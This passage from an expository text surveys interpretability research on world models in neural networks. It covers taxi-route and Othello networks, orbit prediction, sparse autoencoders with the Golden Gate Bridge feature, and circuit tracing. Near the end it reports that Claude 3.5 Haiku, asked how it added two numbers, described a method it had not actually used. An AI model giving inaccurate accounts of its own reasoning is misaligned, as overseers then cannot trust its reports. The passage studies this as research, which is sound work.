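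For new pairs of starting point and destination, between 96 and 99 per cent of the three networks' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. A harder test used pairs of journeys that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Such journeys can continue in exactly the same ways, so a network with a sound map should treat them alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

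Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. They kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when a route required one. For the random-walk network, the map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional random errors did not explain these streets, because when Vafa and colleagues added such errors to true routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to Manhattan.

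Detours exposed the weakness. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's moves with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. With 1 per cent of moves replaced, a route of forty moves, about the average in the training data, has roughly a one in three chance of including a detour, so a single detour seems usually to have been enough to make the network fail. The random-walk network was far more robust, with 74 per cent of its routes valid even when random moves replaced three-quarters of its own.

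Vafa and colleagues concluded from outputs alone that none of the networks had recovered the street map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk network and found a largely accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026).

The researchers found a direction in the network's activity for nearly every intersection. They could use these directions to identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activity to change the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network's next move led from the new position to the destination. The network never made that move without an edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of trials when the edit used the directions of random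 intersections.

The network also had a record of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction representing an intersection, supplied a legal move and checked which other intersection's activity grew most. For 76.6 per cent of the streets, it was the intersection the move led to. The network separately recorded which way the destination lay. When they removed this "compass", the network's moves remained legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

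The network has a good map but produces bad routes because, according to Beckmann and colleagues, features stored in superposition interfere with each other. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they partly overlap. On an ordinary journey, the signal for the taxi's true position stands out. It weakens when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and still has 20 or more to go, which almost never happened in training but is much more common in the tests. Another intersection's signal can then become stronger, and the network makes a move that would be legal somewhere else.

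Many of these confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. A network that mistakes one such intersection for another will usually still make a legal move, and it can then recover its true position from its record of recent moves.

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the network's signal for the correct position after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. Success in a detour test rose less, from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Errors in tracking position therefore explain most of the network's illegal moves on ordinary journeys, but correcting them left most of the detour failures in place.

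The same methods gave a very different result for the other two networks:

| Training routes | Valid routes | Valid with 10% random detours | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, distances varied | 96% | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The first two columns of figures come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. The original conclusion still holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. They represent direction adequately but the street layout poorly, which is enough to produce valid routes until something pushes them off course.

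The variety of the training routes most likely explains the difference. Random walks show where every kind of turn leads, including wrong ones, whereas shortest routes leave out most wrong turns. The random-walk network also had about forty times as much training data as the shortest-route network. But quantity alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the network with varied distances had fourteen times as much data and its map was no better than the shortest-route network's.

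Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well on their measures and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The one trained on championship games, in which experts avoid bad moves, failed immediately.

### Orbits without gravitation

A network can also predict accurately from a model that is correct but leaves out the cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three co-authors trained a transformer on the paths of planets around a star. It predicted the planets' positions accurately. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which states that the force between two bodies is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

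The researchers gave the network a little information about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. Someone who works with Newton's law should find it easy to go from orbits to forces. When the network had to predict forces, a program that searches for formulas to fit data returned a nonsensical law for its predictions. The researchers also report that networks that do better on this kind of test learn related new tasks better, so the missing law matters in practice.

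Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the training set-up caused the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with random starting representations, so neighbouring positions were initially no more related than positions at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained network's tokens, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network that cannot represent distances properly is unlikely to find a law about them.

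They made three changes. The network received coordinates as ordinary numbers, it trained on slightly inaccurate positions so that small errors would not build up, and it could use only the most recent positions. The last change matters because Newton's law is local in time. Over a short interval Δ*t*, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(Δ*t*)²,

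where **a** is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. With a long record of earlier positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did in the seventeenth century, and continued the curve. With a short record, it developed representations of the forces.

Liu and colleagues pushed the network towards Newton's law of gravitation by taking away the information it needed for Kepler's method, but none of their three changes contains that law, and the network had to get it from the data. The ellipse is a correct description of the orbit, not just a surface correlation, and astronomers used it for decades before anyone could explain it. The long-record network lacks the principle that would connect the orbit with other effects of gravity, because predicting one kind of sequence accurately did not require it.

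### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers exposed the flaws in the networks for Manhattan and the planets by changing the task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that cannot be tested this way. Each takes the coordinates of a point in a picture and gives the point's colour, so a single image shows its output for every possible input. Both networks produce the same picture of a skull.

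One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Its structure grew as the pictures became more elaborate. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form without changing its computations. They trained the other network by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the finished picture of a skull.

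Each neuron also responds to every point in the picture, so its activity can be drawn as an image too. In the Picbreeder network, these images show an orderly build-up, in which later parts reuse the regularities of earlier ones. The images from the trained network are disorganised. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, meaning that separate pieces of the network do the same job, and entangled, meaning that parts that should be independent interfere with one another. They give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background.

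Researchers can see the difference by varying one parameter over a range and redrawing the picture at each value. If one part of a network produces the symmetry of a face, changing a parameter that comes after that part will alter both sides together, and the result will still be a face. If the network has built each side separately, a similar change will distort one side and leave the other alone. Kumar and colleagues report that the orderly networks were far better at producing meaningful variations in this way.

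They suspect that the usual training, towards one fixed goal, also tends to produce fractured and entangled representations in large models. This could make the models worse at subjects with little training data, at creative work and at learning new things without disturbing what they have already learned. They present this as a hypothesis and do not claim that gradient descent must have this effect or that Picbreeder's method is better in general.

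The skull result may not carry over to language models. The two networks differed in their histories as well as in the method that set their parameters. Picbreeder's had passed through a long series of simpler pictures, while the trained network had only one picture to match. A language model also trains towards a single goal, but predicting text involves a vast range of tasks, which may favour parts that can serve many of them. The evidence from other small networks is mixed. Othello-GPT's local rules look like a fractured version of one rule, but the modular addition network learned a single procedure for its whole table through ordinary training.

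*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in more general terms. Whether two representations count as equivalent depends on what has to stay the same. Many representations are equivalent if only their outputs have to match, but far fewer are if they also have to respond the same way to interventions. The two skull networks are equivalent only by the looser standard.

The hidden-process objection is right that outputs do not determine the process behind them. Block's lookup table illustrated a similar point with an imaginary machine, and the skull networks are real examples. Even a complete record of their outputs would not reveal which network had produced them, but Kumar and colleagues found out by looking at the neurons. The uncertainty does not always count against the machine. The impossible street map made the random-walk network look worse than it was, whereas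 the valid routes made the shortest-route network look better than it was.

A finding about whether one network has a world model may not hold for another. The three Manhattan networks had the same type of architecture and the same training objective, and all produced valid routes, but only one had a good map. These results contradict both the claim that sequence predictors never have world models and the claim that good predictors always do.

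### Can a probe find anything it looks for?

These conclusions depend on probes and interventions, and both can mislead. A probe is itself a trained system, and a powerful enough one could do the computation that its user attributes to the network. For example, a large enough probe could learn to work out the Othello board from a list of moves alone. Its success would then show only that the network had retained the moves.

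Interventions are supposed to remove this doubt. Suppose a researcher believes that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. The researcher runs it on 4 + 5 + 6, copies the activity that supposedly represents the 9, and inserts it during a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the researcher is right, the answer should change from 6 to 12. But to make the exchange, the researcher needs a map between aspects of the network's activity and the intermediate sum.

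*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm for its task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal activity. The activity then identifies the input, and a complicated enough map can compute the rest of the algorithm itself.

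They also demonstrated this on language models with random parameters, which cannot reliably complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right answer, "Mary". Yet with a powerful enough map, the results of the interventions agreed with an algorithm for the task in 100 per cent of cases. Passing an intervention test is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the algorithm.

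The problem disappears if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, because a weighted sum is too simple to carry out much of an algorithm on its own. But linear maps miss anything a network represents nonlinearly, and there is evidence that networks represent some things that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the complexity of the map may itself be evidence about the network.

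The evidence for Othello-GPT's board holds up well against this criticism. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the interventions succeed, whereas the Othello probes were trained only to read the board, without regard to the moves the network chose after an edit. Those moves matched the altered board, but they could have failed to. Nanda and colleagues got the same result with a linear probe and a single added direction. The Manhattan edits hold up for similar reasons, since each intersection's direction was just the average activity at that intersection minus the overall average, and random directions rarely worked.

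These precautions support the claim that the networks represent a board and a street map and use those representations. They give less support to any claim that researchers have found the only correct description of how the networks do this, because several algorithms can pass the same test, as Méloux and colleagues showed with tiny logical networks.

### Larger networks

Larger networks can also represent the board internally. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven came to represent the layout of the board. They matched the models' representations to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the representations were very similar across models. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular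 architecture. But the models learned the board from Othello games, so the study does not show how much of the world a language model represents after training on ordinary text.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, which people use outside research and which was then the strongest chess program based on a neural network. They found that the network represents the best moves for later turns, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on these representations. The network therefore does more than record the present position, although it was trained to choose good moves rather than to predict text.

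A smaller network can be more reliable than a larger one. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a much narrower network on the Manhattan random walks, its map was about as good as the large network's, but it lost its place a third as often. A network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move lost its place a sixth as often, and a probe recovered 94.8 per cent of the streets from it.

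Vafa and colleagues tested language models trained on ordinary text with puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 on a measure where the random-walk taxi network had scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues concluded that a language model can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model. They may be right, but their only evidence was GPT-4's answers, and researchers had reached a similar conclusion about the taxi network before anyone found its map.

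## A Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the same tool on a random network

Researchers who examined the networks for Othello and Manhattan knew what to look for because they had the rules of the game and the street map. Nobody has an equivalent guide to what a language model has learned from ordinary text. It might represent bridges, sarcasm, French grammar and millions of other things, and a probe can find only what its user thinks to look for. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to search the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet for features without specifying them in advance. One of the features they found responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It has become a standard example in the dispute over whether language models have concepts, and other researchers have since tested how reliable the tool is.

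### Separating features that share neurons

Individual neurons are hard to read because of superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. Imagine a layer with only two neurons and three features, which the network represents as directions 120° apart:

bridges = (1, 0)
hospitals = (−0.5, 0.87)
poems = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activity is −0.5 when the text mentions a hospital or a poem, so those two subjects can't be told apart from that neuron alone, but all three subjects can be told apart from both neurons. This works only if the features are rarely active at the same time. If all three were equally active, their directions would cancel out and both neurons' activity would be zero.

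A large layer has room for many more features. Two random directions in a space with *N* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*N*, where 0 means a right angle. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.01. If 300 features are active at a strength of 1, their overlaps with any other feature typically add up to about √300 × 0.01 = 0.17, small enough to ignore. If a million were active, the overlaps would add up to about 10, much larger than the strength of any active feature. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one token.

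A sparse autoencoder is a second network that uses this sparsity to separate the features:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity **x** of one layer at each token.
2. The first half of the autoencoder assigns each of its features a strength *f*ᵢ, which is either zero or positive.
3. The second half multiplies each feature's direction **d**ᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a reconstruction **x̂** of the original activity.
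4. Training adjusts the strengths and directions to reduce the average loss.

If every direction has a length of 1, the loss is

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The two-neuron layer shows why the penalty matters. The activity (−0.5, 0.87) could come from hospitals at strength 1, or from bridges at 1, hospitals at 2 and poems at 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training leads to the first. The penalty also makes a sparse autoencoder leave out some of the activity, even when it has found the right features. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when hospitals have a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, because the last 0.05 would add more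 to the penalty than it would take off the error.

The loss has no term for bridges or any other concept. Training produces a numbered list of directions, and people or other language models then have to work out what each one responds to.

### The bridge feature and its tests

Researchers had already used the method on small language models, including one with a single layer, but nobody knew whether it would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. They recorded activity halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three autoencoders on it, one with about 1 million features, one with 4 million and one with 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

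Some features covered a broad subject. One responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. The bridge feature was much narrower, and the evidence for it came from three tests.

The first was sensitivity, or whether the feature is active when the bridge comes up. Beckmann and Queloz report that it responded to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF" and to mentions in different languages. They report that it also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on activity from text.

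The second test was specificity, or whether the feature is active only when the bridge comes up. A feature for famous landmarks would pass the first test but fail this one. Templeton and colleagues gave another model, Claude 3 Opus, about 1,000 examples of text that had activated the feature. It rated each from 0 (the bridge was irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identified the text). The examples with the strongest activity almost all referred to the bridge, while weaker activity also occurred for similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the ratings by hand. They had chosen this feature because it was easy to interpret, so its results are weak evidence about the average feature.

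In the third test, Templeton and colleagues intervened by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum, which made the model bring conversations on any subject back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model normally explained that it was an AI and had none, but with the feature held high it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude.

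### Why this might count as a concept

Like the feature for eyes, the bridge feature connects very different appearances of one thing, which is why Beckmann and Queloz regard it as the counterpart of a human concept. They also consider the sceptical reply that any system that predicts text well has to compress it, so its internal variables will correlate with things in the world whether or not it has concepts of them. They think the intervention answers this, because it shows that the feature helps cause what the model writes. They also mention that many philosophers think someone who has a concept must be able to apply it wrongly. A model that describes itself as a bridge appears to have done so.

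The intervention is weaker evidence than it looks because it sets the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside anything that happens in ordinary use. It shows that the feature *can* make the model write about the bridge, but the model might rely on something else when it answers an ordinary question about the bridge's colour. A better test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model can no longer state facts about this bridge but can still state facts about others. That would show that the model needs the feature to state facts about the bridge, which is the role that makes the feature a concept.

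### Is the feature about the bridge?

Philosophers distinguish the part of a system that carries information from the information itself, which they call its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" for both. A direction in a network's activity is a carrier, and the Golden Gate Bridge is a possible content. Templeton and colleagues identified the carrier and measured what activates it. Whether that direction is about the bridge, or only about how people write about the bridge, depends on what gives an internal state its content.

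Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that is brilliant at finding patterns, but has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has made for coconuts, it can reply with general praise without knowing what a coconut is. But it cannot help when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks.

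Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus has seen only the expressions, so they argue that it will never learn what speakers intend to communicate, however many expressions it collects.

Bender and Koller make two claims with their octopus story. The first is a prediction about behaviour, that the octopus will fail in unfamiliar situations. This is less convincing for a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about catapults and bears and can give usable advice on both. The second is that the octopus does not understand what its words mean, even when its replies are right. Better replies do not affect this claim, because Bender and Koller had already accepted that the octopus would do well at small talk.

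Claude 3 Sonnet also differs from the octopus in accepting images. A photograph of the bridge has a causal connection with the bridge that the word "bridge" lacks. Light reaches the human brain as patterns of nerve impulses, so a critic who calls an image file just one more pattern on the cable would have to explain why those impulses can supply meaning when pixels cannot.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer a different reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025). Like Goldstein and Levinstein, they appeal to a history of selection, which on their theory gives an internal state the function of representing something. For example, natural selection kept certain nerve cells in frogs that respond to small dark moving objects because they helped frogs catch flies. On this theory the cells represent food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Beckmann and Queloz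 summarise how the theory applies to language models. Training also selects, because it keeps changes that improve the model's output. If it kept the bridge feature because responding to the bridge improved the output, the feature has the function of representing the bridge, and its activity when the model describes itself is an error.

It is hard to say what training selected the feature *for*. Training on text prediction rewards a model for predicting the next word, even if the resulting statement is false. If most writers thought the bridge was made of gold, a model would make better predictions by repeating their mistake. The feature's function might then be to track what people write about the bridge. Mollo and Millière's strongest case is the later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers. If the raters mark down false statements, the facts about the bridge help determine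 which changes to the model are kept. Mollo and Millière argue that training on text alone can have a similar effect, but only in limited domains.

No finding about the inside of the network could settle this dispute, because both sides think the answer depends at least partly on facts outside it. Bender and Koller require a connection with things beyond language, and Mollo and Millière require a history of selection. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of Claude 3 Sonnet. The copy would have the same bridge feature and pass the same three tests, but nothing would have selected the feature, so on Mollo and Millière's theory it would represent nothing. The tests are still relevant, since a feature that responded to any use of the word "golden" would be a poor candidate for representing the bridge on either view.

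### Readable features in a random network

All of this assumes that the autoencoder finds features the model has learned. Applying the same method to a network that has learned nothing tests that assumption. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of those models. For one version, they replaced every parameter with a random number but kept the average and spread of each group of parameters. For another, they used the models before any training.

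They then measured how easy the features were to describe. For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random, and a language model wrote a description of each from examples of text that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of both about equally well. In the smallest models, the trained versions still did better.

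The random networks' features were readable because most of them responded to a single token. One responded to "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another responded to "Christian" in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. Both features are easy to describe, but a network that had learned what the words mean would have some use for distinguishing these cases.

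A little algebra shows how such features can survive in a network with random parameters. Suppose the activity for a token is a sum of a few directions **d**ⱼ with strengths *z*ⱼ. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

*W*(Σ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ) = Σ *z*ⱼ(*W***d**ⱼ).

The directions have changed but keep the same strengths, so an autoencoder can still separate them. A real network has steps that this equation leaves out, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps also preserved the structure of their input, and may even have strengthened it. As a control, they gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred. This left no consistent structure to pass on, and the readability score fell almost to the level of guessing.

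Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but not in the random versions. Some features of the trained models responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe. Earlier studies of chess-playing networks and of a one-layer language model had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues reply that concepts in chess need not be rare in the way concepts in language are, and that the one-layer result agrees with their own findings for small models.

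The bridge feature responds to a description, a translation and a picture that share no tokens, and a random network has no way to learn that these belong together. This is the reason to call the feature a concept, and it doesn't depend on the feature being easy to describe, so the comparison leaves it intact. The study does undermine the more general claim that a model must have millions of concepts because an autoencoder produced millions of features with sensible descriptions.

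### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They mainly used Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. In one version, the features kept the random directions they started with. In a second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In a third, random numbers fixed the pattern of text each feature responded to.

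In one of their tests, causal editing, the researchers replace some of the active features from a sentence about Paris with those from a sentence about Tokyo. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The table gives editing and reconstruction scores from two autoencoder designs. A perfect score in either column would be 1.

| Version | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
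|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Responses fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The partly random autoencoders also scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on how easy their features were to describe (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well a single feature could identify a subject such as a profession (0.69 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high marks on the usual measures do not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

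The second row is the most damaging result, but features kept near a random start still had plenty of freedom to turn towards something the model had learned. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. That is far more than the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma 2's layers, which have 2,304 dimensions. Reconstruction and editing became clearly worse when the directions could not move at all, but even those versions did well enough to show that a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own. This applies to the bridge intervention too, since any direction that overlapped enough with the model's own representation of the bridge might have had a similar effect.

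Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best found 43 per cent. The features they missed were the rare ones. When every feature was equally common, the best design found 99.9 per cent, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

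### Activity that the features leave out

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet reconstructed at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activity they were trained on. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test shows why we cannot infer from this that they found about two-thirds of the model's features. The remaining variation could be random noise, features too rare for the autoencoders to learn, or information that the model does not represent as directions.

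Some of what the autoencoders miss matters to what the model can do. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest autoencoder. They acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Making an autoencoder larger does not automatically fill the gaps. In the one with 34 million features, about 65 per cent were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving fewer than 12 million in use. In 2024, OpenAI researchers measured how much an autoencoder loses by replacing activity in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

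Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in practical tests. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the model's raw activity was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on. Probes that used an autoencoder's features did worse on those requests. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison favoured the ordinary probe in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering things that nobody has thought to label, but the result makes it harder to argue that their features are the units in which the model works.

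### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had raised a similar worry about research on brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard methods from their field to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They chose it because engineers know exactly how it works. The simulated chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as its behaviour.

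Jonas and Kording removed the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped one of the games but not the other two. Each of these transistors does a small general job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the screen, although this was not their function. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure, but not how the chip processes information.

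Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they look for correlations and switch off parts of a network. The bridge feature is better supported than a *Donkey Kong* transistor would be. Templeton and colleagues checked it against a wide range of text, whereas Jonas and Kording's chip had only three behaviours. Strengthening the feature also made the model write about the bridge instead of breaking down. But the chip shows that a label can fit the available examples and still be wrong about what the part does.

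The chip result also counts against a hasty version of the hidden-process objection, the claim that we should not credit a machine with understanding while we cannot see how it gets its answers. The methods failed on a chip with a clear and well-documented design, so their failure on a language model is not evidence that the model lacks an organised way of working.

### The state of the method in late 2026

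Researchers have found features in some of the largest commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but most independent checks use much smaller open models. Outsiders cannot repeat the study of Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters or disclosed how many there are. This part of the opacity comes from commercial secrecy and safety concerns, so better tools would not remove it.

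The recurring faults in sparse autoencoders listed in the survey by Barez and colleagues include features that are never active, duplicate features, and features with unexpected gaps. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may fail to respond to "snake" because a separate feature for snakes responds instead. The results also depend on the random numbers used to start training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different starting numbers, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared.

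Another fault is splitting, where a small autoencoder has one feature for bridges but a larger one has separate features for suspension bridges, railway bridges and the Golden Gate. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true features, but Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true set. Biologists study cells, organs or whole animals depending on the question, without deciding which level is the real one. Similarly, someone who wants to control a model's output may need different features from someone who wants to know why it generalises. This is a good answer to splitting, but a weaker one to the dependence on random starting numbers, because nobody chooses those numbers to suit a purpose.

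Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that the categories in such accounts may come from the researchers rather than the model. They also doubt that a list of features is the kind of explanation users need. Their example is a clinic that gives chest-pain patients one point for an abnormal heart tracing, one for a blood marker of heart damage and half a point for being over 65, and sends anyone with at least two points to a specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points. If the blood test is positive, the total rises to 2.5, and everyone can see that the test changed the decision. A chatbot's explanation does not commit it to any such rule. Their complaint is about how people can use and check a system. That matters a great deal in a clinic, but a doctor whose judgement can't be reduced to points may still understand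 medicine very well.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) judge that current methods are still far from explaining everything these models do. A researcher who finds a feature for deception or for a London borough learns something about the model, but failing to find one does not show that the model lacks the concept, because the lists of features are incomplete. Features from a single layer also do not show how the model gets from one step to the next. Researchers have developed related tools to study this by following features across layers, but Anthropic's team reported in 2025 that its version gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

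## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers and how it says it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can answer 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any working. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed features from layer to layer to find out how. When they asked the model how it had got its answer, it described a method it had not used.

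The way the model adds raises the question of whether many partial mechanisms can together amount to understanding. Its mistaken description of how it adds is relevant to the own-reasons objection, which is that anyone who understands can say why they answered as they did, and that a network cannot.

### How circuit tracing works

Instead of a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activity of one layer, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool called a transcoder, which learns to imitate the computation itself. Their method, circuit tracing, has five steps:

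1. A transformer alternates between attention and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a transcoder to do the work of the neurons with features, only a few of which are active at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run Haiku on a single prompt and put the transcoder in place of the neurons. Where its results differ from Haiku's, they add a correction. They copy the attention pattern from Haiku unchanged.
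3. With the corrections and the attention pattern fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:
   input to feature *t* = Σ (activity of feature *s* × strength of the link from *s* to *t*) + corrections and constants.
   Each term in the sum is the contribution of one earlier feature.
4. They draw the features and their contributions as a graph, delete the weak links, and group features that have related meanings and play the same part.
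5. The graph describes the imitation, so they test it by intervening on Haiku itself.

Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time.

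The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Nobody can interpret the corrections, and the method takes the attention pattern as given instead of explaining it. The interventions hold the activity of some layers fixed, which guarantees that certain effects within those layers match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

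Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Haiku, but they can try the method on open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### Two paths to 95

To see what the features for addition do, the researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that responds to the size of the result appears as a diagonal band, because sums with the same result lie on a diagonal. A feature that responds to last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

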